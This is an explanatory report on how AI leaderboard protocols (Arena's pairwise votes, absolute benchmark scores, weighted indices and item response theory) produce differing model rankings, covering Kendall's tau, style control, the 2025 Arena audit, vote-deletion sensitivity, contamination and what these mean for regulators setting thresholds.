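# Rank reversals across AI leaderboards and the choice of evaluation protocols for regulation

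## Leaderboards, grading protocols and why regulators use them

An AI leaderboard is a published ranking of AI models, most often of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some leaderboards rank models by public votes on which of two answers is better. Others rank them by how many questions they get right on a fixed test, or by grading every answer against a written list of criteria. The same models often rank differently depending on the method. This matters beyond specialist circles because public bodies use test results to decide which models a law covers, whether a chatbot meets a safety standard, and which systems to buy, and to compare one country's AI with another's.

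### What goes into a score

Most interest is in frontier models, roughly the most capable models at a given time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term in this loose sense. It is guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. Statutes need a more precise definition, and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, regardless of its test scores.

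A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. (The Network's guidance calls this an "evaluation", a word that others reserve for the whole testing process.) GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. Testers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score near the top, because it no longer separates them. One example is in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model by the US government's model-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Five strong models scored between 97.1% and 100% on a set of 30 competition maths problems, a difference of less than one problem.

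A few lines of code can grade multiple-choice answers. Open-ended answers need a judge, which may be a person or, increasingly, another language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to check a model judge's grades against human grades on a sample, because a judge's biases can shift every score on the leaderboard.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software and settings that run the test, including the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the amount of text it may produce and the number of attempts it gets. CAISI found that maths scores came out 5–10% lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai, the developer, had supplied. The prompt only set a format (an explanation, then the exact answer, then a confidence level), but leaving it out lowered scores by more than the entire gap between the five models on that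 30-problem test.

A protocol consists of the tasks, the settings, the judge, the scoring rule, and the arithmetic that turns many results into one score or rank. Changing any of these can change a model's position. In February 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, discovered that the answer checker behind its leaderboard had been rejecting correct maths answers because of their formatting. It repaired the checker and rescored 3,751 submissions. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average result on the maths test rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, although the models and questions were the same. The final arithmetic also matters. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports that University of Michigan researchers applied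 four ranking methods to the same votes and got different results.

### One question, three protocols

To illustrate the differences, suppose a user has borrowed $2,000 at 5% simple annual interest and wants to know the total debt after three years. Simple interest accrues only on the original sum, so the right answer is $2,300.

Model A's answer is that figure and nothing else. Model B's answer is three well-organized paragraphs that separate the sum borrowed from the interest and show the balance year by year, with a warning that late fees would add to the total and a suggestion to check the contract for them. But its calculation wrongly charges interest on the interest, giving a total of $2,315.

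If ten people compared the two answers side by side without seeing the models' names, perhaps seven would vote for Model B, because its answer looks more careful and its mistake takes some arithmetic to find. Arena, the best-known voting site (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), collects votes like these on a large scale. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor records a preference. A statistical method then converts the wins and losses into a pairwise rating for each model.

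If a tester marks the answers against a key that contains only the figure $2,300, Model A gets one point and Model B gets none, so Model A wins. The share of points a model earns over a whole test is called an absolute score because the tester can compute it without looking at any other model.

Finally, grade both answers with a checklist, or rubric. It has five items, worth one point each:

- the total is correct
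- the answer separates the sum borrowed from the interest
- it shows the working year by year
- it warns about fees
- it sends the borrower to the contract

Model A scores 1 out of 5 and Model B scores 4, so Model B wins again. But if the checklist's writer had given the correct total five points and each other item one, Model A would have won by 5 to 4. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, is a real test of this type. The UK government's *HealthBench* documentation describes 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-validated criteria (more than 48,000 in all), and a language model as the judge.

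The three methods are working correctly but have different estimands, the statistical term for the quantity a score should estimate. The vote estimates how often readers prefer one model's answers to another's, the answer key estimates how often a model gets the figure right, and the checklist estimates how much of its author's idea of a good answer the model supplies. The right estimand depends on what the tester wanted to know. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The answer key has high construct validity as a test of interest calculations, but much less as a test of how well a model advises borrowers.

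### Kendall's tau

A leaderboard averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, so the accidents of single answers mostly cancel out, but the effects of a model's habits remain. If Model B always writes long, well-organised answers with an occasional wrong figure, it will keep gaining votes and losing marks. To measure how much disagreement remains after averaging, researchers compare whole rankings, often with a statistic called Kendall's tau.

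The calculation goes through the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Suppose one leaderboard ranks three models A-B-C and another ranks them A-C-B. Of the three pairs, both boards put A above B and A above C, but they disagree about B and C. That makes two concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

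A tau of 0.33 looks like very poor agreement for two rankings that differ by a single swap, which is one reason to convert it into the share of pairs that the two rankings reverse. Since 1 − τ equals 2D/(C + D), that share is (1 − τ)/2, or one third in this example. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, reports tau alongside "pairwise accuracy", the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which is two thirds in this example.

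The conversion works only without ties. When there are ties, researchers generally use a variant called tau-b, which *GenRubric* (2026) applies to the scores that machine-written and expert-written rubrics give to the same answers. If T₁ pairs tie only in the first ranking and T₂ only in the second,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_1)(C + D + T_2)}}.$$

If the second leaderboard had ranked B and C equally, tau-b would be 2/√6, or about 0.82. The formula (1 − τ)/2 would then give a reversal rate of 9%, even though the leaderboards reverse no pairs.

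By this measure, the protocols disagree, but far from completely. *Before the Action* (2026) ranked the same models by head-to-head comparison and by rubric grades, and found a tau between 0.52 and 0.82, depending on the subject area. If there were no ties, the two protocols ordered between 9% and 24% of model pairs differently.

Agreement can look much worse across entirely different leaderboards. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of longer conversations in European languages, compared its own ranking of five models with four others. The taus imply that, of the ten pairs of models, two were reversed against the LMArena voting board (0.60), three against GPQA Diamond (0.40), four against Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions (0.20), and five against BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web (0.00). Shuffling the models at random would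 also reverse five pairs on average. These figures are weak evidence because, with only five models, one swap moves tau by 0.2, and the study treats the values as descriptive only. The boards also differ in subject and language as well as in grading, so the figures cannot show which of those differences reordered the models.

Tau also gives a swap between first and second place the same weight as a swap between ninth and tenth, regardless of how far apart the swapped models' scores are.

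### What public bodies do with the results

Developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and buyers use them to decide whether it can take over particular tasks, according to Burden and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

One way regulators use benchmarks is to decide which models fall under a rule. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", defined by comparison with the most advanced models, and lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for identifying them. *Recital 111* adds that these benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, which amounts to a demand for construct validity.

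California avoids the issue for now by counting training operations, which a developer can estimate before training starts, unlike a place on a leaderboard. But the state has also ordered its Department of Technology to advise, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, on whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. The department would probably need to consult a ranking to answer that.

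Other rules set a pass mark, a fixed score that a system has to reach. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a service's sampled outputs to contain none of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to breaches of privacy. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. It specifies what the bank must cover but not the questions themselves.

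Governments also buy AI. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the US government, evaluate models on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI. *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that GSA expects the help to include how to "select and interpret benchmarks". GSA probably needs this help, since NIST had written two months earlier, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a testing programme that NIST has since started, which uses data that developers cannot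 see so that the test material does not leak into training and inflate the scores. The programme begins with models that handle images as well as text.

Governments also use scores to compare countries' AI capabilities. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested at the time, was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was about two months.

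In all of these settings, when protocols disagree, the choice between them can decide who complies. Suppose a rule places duties on the makers of the two most capable models in the tau example. It binds the makers of A and B under the order A-B-C, but the makers of A and C under the order A-C-B, even though neither the models nor the law has changed. A rule covering only the top model would bind the maker of A under both orders. The choice of protocol therefore matters for a particular rule if the models that trade places sit on opposite sides of the legal line, which cannot be determined just from whether tau is high or low.

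Like rankings, pass marks can depend on the evaluation protocol. If one judge clears 91% of a service's outputs and another clears 89% of the same outputs, the service meets a 90% standard under the first judge and misses it under the second. The EU provision on high-impact capabilities mentions benchmarks but names no test, judge or aggregation rule. Anyone who uses benchmarks to apply it has to choose all three, and for a model near the threshold, those choices may determine whether the extra obligations apply.

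## Pairwise ratings: ranking models by head-to-head votes

Arena started in 2023 as a project of the research group LMSYS and later became a company, initially called LMArena. Its main leaderboard ranks chatbots only by votes, and researchers have studied it more closely than any similar site, so it is a good example of how pairwise ratings work and where they go wrong.

### From votes to ratings

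Arena's visitors can pick one of the two anonymous answers or call a tie, and the site reveals which models wrote them only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes after the reveal don't count, and neither do votes in the mode where users choose the two models themselves. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also describes filters that remove votes on prompts that try to make a model identify itself (under 4% of votes), votes on surplus copies of the most common prompts (around 10%) and, since September 2025, votes from users who seem to vote arbitrarily.

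Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry method, which dates from 1952. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, using all the votes at once. Arena's first version used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games.

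Arena dropped Elo's procedure but kept its scale, on which the same formula reads

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Suppose Model A has a rating of 1,300 and Model B has 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A's predicted win share is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 100-point lead is large near the top of the leaderboard, yet voters would still prefer B's answer more than a third of the time. With a 10-point lead, A's predicted share is 51.4%.

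If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, then A leads C by 200 points, and the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time. Arena can therefore rank models that voters have never compared directly, but this works only if a single number describes each model's strength. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings could reproduce all three results.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), the University of Michigan study behind the four-method comparison in the previous section, tested this on 244,978 Arena match-ups. Among triples in which one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, the Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of cases and Elo in 68%. But Elo was better at predicting votes held back for testing, scoring 0.90 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry.

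### Ties, intervals and the missing zero

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. Arena counts every clear vote as two wins and every tie as one win and one loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). If model A gets 50 votes, model B gets 20, and 30 are ties, A has 130 wins to B's 70. That 65% share corresponds to a lead of about 108 points. Arena's developers also suggested dropping ties, which would give A 50 wins out of 70 and a lead of about 159 points from the same votes.

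The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction or rank. Because the votes don't determine where the scale starts, Arena set it by assigning 1,114 points to an older model, Mixtral-8x7B. A rating of 1,300 therefore means nothing by itself, and a model with 1,400 points isn't "twice as good" as one with 700. A law that set a pass mark in Arena points would also have to specify the reference model and its assigned rating.

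Each rating comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range showing how much the rating might have differed with another sample of votes. Until July 2025, Arena calculated the intervals by redrawing the votes at random many times and refitting the ratings each time. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same answer much faster. Arena also gives less weight to frequent match-ups so that heavily sampled models don't dominate the fit, a change that made the intervals wider.

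Arena turns the intervals into a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could plausibly have. The worst is the model's rank when its score is at the bottom of its interval and every other model's score is at the top of its own. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, gives an example with ten leading models from data released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, because its interval lay above all the others. Grok 4 was third with 1,093 points, but its interval ran from 1,078 to 1,108, which gives it a rank spread from second to eighth among the ten. A rule for "the top three" would have covered Grok 4 because it ranked third, even though the votes did not establish that rank.

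### Whose preferences, and on what

An Arena rating estimates how often the site's voters prefer a model's answers to those of the opponents it met, on the prompts they brought. (The choice of opponents raises a separate problem, which belongs with the rules for combining rankings.) The voters are disproportionately software developers, and one released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek but none about Chaucer. The voters, prompts and opponents also change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, found that English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

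Arena also changes the mix of prompts. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted the votes. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Voters in these battles also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias. A change like this can raise or lower a model's score even though the model itself is the same.

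Whether the rating is also evidence of capability or safety depends on how closely voters' preferences follow those qualities. The effect of style on votes is the clearest evidence that they sometimes don't.

### Answer length and formatting

In the loan example, Model B won votes with three tidy paragraphs even though its total was wrong. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports a similar experimental result, in which judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

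Arena's own researchers tried to separate the two influences in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for answer length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_i - \text{length}_j}{\text{length}_i + \text{length}_j}$$

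The computer estimates γ, the effect of answer length on votes, together with the models' strengths. Suppose γ is 0.6 and one of two equally strong models writes answers twice as long as the other's. Then z is 1/3 and the wordier model wins 55% of votes. It would appear about 35 points stronger without the length term, but including the term makes the two ratings equal. Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

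Length mattered far more than the other features. Controlling for style dropped GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. These shifts came from a change to the ranking formula, with no change to the votes.

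Style control can take away credit that a model earned, because longer answers may also be better answers, for instance when they show the reasoning behind a result, as Li and colleagues noted. It can also miss some aspects of style, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended it to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena found that style affected voters differently on its search leaderboard, and went back to the plain formula as the default there in August 2025. The style-controlled rating measures something different from the plain one, roughly what voters would prefer if both answers looked alike, and a regulator would have to decide whether it wants to measure that.

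### Llama 4 Maverick and the 2025 audit

Developers can also aim for what voters like. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went to second place on Arena, which confused users who thought it worse than models ranked below it. The likely reason, reported in the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules. The votes for the experimental version were presumably genuine, but they were for a different model from the one Meta had released.

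Singh and colleagues published their audit later the same month, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The researchers mainly objected to private testing, which let a company enter several unreleased models under code names, see how they scored, and publish only the best one. They counted 27 such variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

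Private testing can raise a published score even if all the variants are identical. Every score includes some luck, and picking the highest score tends to pick the luckiest:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k]$$

Here each β̂ is one variant's measured score. To check this on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

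LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the intervals of the identical entries overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from noise.

The size of the benefit is less clear. The audit reports two incompatible figures from its simulation: about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on how widely the researchers spread the simulated scores. It estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. Simple arithmetic supports an effect of roughly this order for identical variants. If 27 copies of a model each had an interval of ±21 points, about as wide as in the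 Cohere test, the best of them would score about 21 points too high on average. With ±10 points, the excess would be about 10.

Real variants differ, though, so the company can also choose the one whose manner voters like best. New votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this selection a good thing because it helps companies find their best models. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's reply didn't address the cherry-picking and that the rejected variants' scores stayed hidden.

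The audit also found large differences in how often models were shown. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Google's models had received an estimated 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena answered that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It also said the audit undercounted open models, which by LMArena's figures made up 40.9%. The audit listed fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

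More exposure means more examples of what Arena's users ask, and Singh and colleagues tested whether training on such examples helps. They trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the two trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it. LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on the real leaderboard is unknown. But such training could plausibly make the two kinds of leaderboard rank models differently, since it more than doubled the win rate on Arena's prompts without improving the MMLU score.

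The audit also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to users, though it had officially retired only 47. The ratings of those 205 models then depend on old prompts, while other models continue to be rated on new ones. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three.

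### How few votes decide first place

Even without favouritism or selection, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues asked how many of 57,477 Arena votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to check whether the leader changed.

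Deleting two votes was enough to move one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, above another version. In both votes, the model that moved up had unexpectedly lost, to models in 43rd and 45th place. Upsets affect ratings strongly because the fit responds to the difference between the result and the prediction. A model with a 400-point lead should win 91% of the time, so a defeat pulls its rating down ten times as hard as a victory pulls it up.

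The same thing happens in sport, where deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top NBA team. MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was more robust, and its top model changed only after 92 of 3,355 expert votes (2.7%) were deleted. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the expert judges and better questions, though MT-Bench also had only six models, so there were fewer chances for a near-tie.

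Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. Their search needed five deletions where Huang and colleagues had found two, so their counts are upper limits on the number of changes needed. They also tried a stricter test, in which one model overtakes another only if its whole confidence interval ends up above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but in several datasets changing 5% of the votes or fewer was still enough. Random changes barely affected the ranking.

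These are worst cases, then, and the two-vote result mostly shows that first and second place were tied. It doesn't mean the 40th model might really be the best. But a legal rule that applies only to the top-ranked model would depend on this sort of difference.

Cheating is a separate risk. Min and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Huang and colleagues, showed that a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Other researchers found that an attacker can work out which model wrote an anonymous answer and vote accordingly. A company that wanted to avoid a costly legal duty might pay for votes against its own model.

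### Arena since the audit

Arena has adopted some of the audit's proposals. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it promises a public list of retired models and says that public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had first promised this only for cases where a company tested more than ten variants in parallel.

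Arena has not adopted the proposal that Singh and colleagues considered most important, to publish every score. Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, although the audit had suggested a maximum of three at a time. Arena also still gives companies the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. A model now needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, down from the 2,000 that LMArena described in 2025, although Arena says it typically collects more.

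Arena now earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, including the kind of company whose models it ranks. In February 2026 it launched Max, a service that uses the votes to send each prompt to the most suitable model.

Some of Arena's newer rankings don't come directly from votes. Its *Product Changelog* lists AutoEvals, launched in July 2026, which ranks models using other AI models trained to predict users' preferences. Agent Arena, launched in June, scores models on longer tasks, using signals such as how often users have to correct them. In October Arena replaced the rules behind one of these signals with an AI judge and a new formula, and many models changed position. Without further detail, "Arena rank" in a statute or contract could now refer to any of several protocols.

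## Absolute scores and the indices built from them

A fixed test needs no voters, because an answer key or a program decides whether each result is right. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model works on by typing commands into a computer, and the model passes a task only if its work passes all of that task's automatic checks. With n tasks and k runs of each, the score is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}$$

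where x is 1 if the model passes task i on run j and 0 if it doesn't.

An absolute score estimates how often a model succeeds on a particular set of tasks under particular settings, and changing the settings can change the score a lot.

### What the tester has to fix

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes rankings, lets a model take up to 500 steps on each Terminal-Bench task and averages three runs. Across its tests, it caps the output of ordinary models at 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It lets reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, produce as many tokens as their developers allow. That seems sensible, since a uniform cap might cut reasoning models off before they reach an answer, but another tester could reasonably choose differently and get different scores.

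Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much work they do on a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its composite index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost about ten times as much per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same developer, scored one point higher at maximum effort than Opus 5.5 did at low effort.

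The number of attempts alone can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose Model A always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while Model B has a 50% chance on every task. On a single attempt, A leads by 60% to 50%. If one success in five attempts is enough, B leads by 97% to 60%. If a model has to succeed all five times, A leads by 60% to 3%. Someone worried about a model breaking into computer systems might care about one success in five, while a company automating its payroll would want five out of five. Artificial Analysis generally counts single attempts, a rule known as pass@1.

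Even the tasks can differ between scores reported under the same benchmark name. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, but the research group Epoch AI runs only 484 of them, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI also substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026. GDP.pdf has 100 questions about long documents. Artificial Analysis and the test's creator, Surge AI, both use these questions, but they feed the documents to the models differently and use different judges. Artificial Analysis therefore warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

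### Saturation and leaked answers

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Artificial Analysis dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the test had saturated.

It was less clear why progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI, which had published the benchmark in 2024, investigated whether the remaining tasks were too hard or faulty. It examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. If no independent solution could pass those tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, close to the best model's 80.9%.

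OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions have appeared in models' training data. A model that remembers the official solution can pass a task whose faulty tests reject other correct solutions.

One defence is to keep the questions or the answers private. Private material made up 20% of the Artificial Analysis index in version 4.1, 40% in September and 60% in version 5, which came out on 27 October. But outsiders can't search a private test for the kind of faults OpenAI found in a public one.

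Replacing easy questions can also favour some models. For its physics test, CritPt, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt, leaving 40. An eighth model that failed some of those 30 would have trailed the seven on the full test, but those failures don't count on the shorter one.

Benchmark contamination doesn't necessarily change the order of models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to adjust the price of AI services for quality, then repeated the calculation without the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The two rankings of models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998. But the distances between models changed enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73-point annual fall (roughly a halving each year). Pass marks depend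 on those distances, as does any claim about how far one model trails another, such as CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Zhu's result is an average over many models, so leaks could still help some developers more than others. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight models are more aggressively optimised for benchmarks, which would make them look closer to proprietary models than they are.

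### Weighted averages

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks, so several organisations combine many of them into a composite index. The simplest method is a weighted average. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

| Category | Test | What counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Pairwise rating of work on long office projects | 15% |
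| | AutomationBench-AA | Objectives met in business software, with zero for breaking a safeguard | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers that meet every item on a rubric | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that pass tests and a rubric | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks that pass every check | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks that pass every check | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Correct answers to physics problems | 10% |
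| General | AA-Omniscience | Correct facts (10%) and avoiding made-up ones (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Correct answers to hard academic questions | 10% |

Tests with a rubric or a pairwise element carry 35% of the index's weight, so the index isn't purely absolute. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-style rating R, which Artificial Analysis converts to a share with (R − 500)/2000, limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to the index. Since ratings can change as new models arrive, the company freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model.

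The weights depend on a judgment about which tasks matter, and that judgment changes. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that version 5 of its index leaves out. By the end of October, it had dropped tests carrying 54% of the June weight and was using new versions of the rest. Raschka (2026), who lists the scores in an online gallery of model designs, warns that a difference between scores from two versions of the index may reflect the tests as well as the models.

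A small example shows how weights reverse two models. Suppose Model A scores 70% on coding and 50% on knowledge, while Model B scores 55% and 62%. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 58.5. If coding gets only 40% of the weight, B leads by 59.2 to 58. They tie at the coding weight w where A's 15-point lead on coding cancels B's 12-point lead on knowledge:

$$15w = 12(1 - w), \qquad w = \frac{12}{27} \approx 0.44$$

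If A were ahead on both tests, no weights could put B first. But a frontier model is rarely ahead of its rivals on every test. When version 5 came out, six models each led at least one of the nine tests, so extreme enough weights could have put any of them first.

In some studies, less extreme changes have smaller effects. *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents run an online store, normally gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. With these weights, Gemini 3.8 Flash beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538. With 50% for business results and 40% for reliability, GPT-5.6 Sol wins by 0.619 to 0.608, but the other five models keep their places. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, averages nine measures. Using the median instead of the mean produced nearly the same ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.974), with the same five models in the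 top five.

*BenchScope* (2026) found a much less stable first place in a ranking of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. Moderate random changes to the weights produced a new leader 19% of the time. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH, gave nearly the same information (a correlation of 0.96), so together they worked like one benchmark with double weight. Dropping MMLU-Pro barely changed the overall ranking (a tau of 0.946), but the leader fell to fourth. A ranking of that many models is bound to have near-ties at the top, so the 19% figure may not apply to a dozen frontier models. Even with so few models, though, overlapping benchmarks can make nominally equal weights quite unequal in effect.

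### Item response theory

A weighted average works only if every model has a score on every test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing, can compare people who took different exams. Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* describes the theory's main purpose as placing each person on a scale for something that nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge.

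In the one-parameter form, each AI model m has an ability θ and each question i has a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(m \text{ answers } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the opponent. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Suppose Model A took only an easy test, with questions of difficulty 0, and got 73% right. Model B took only a hard test, with questions of difficulty 2, and got 50%. A has the higher score, but 73% at difficulty 0 implies an ability of 1, and 50% at difficulty 2 implies an ability of 2. The formula predicts that A would get 27% on the hard test and B would get 88% on the easy one, so B is the stronger model.

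The tests' difficulties are estimated from models that took both. If Model C got 62% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one, its ability is 0.5 above the first difficulty and 1.5 below the second, so the two difficulties are 2 apart. When all the models answer the same questions, the one-parameter form ranks them by how many they get right.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a related model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

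$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

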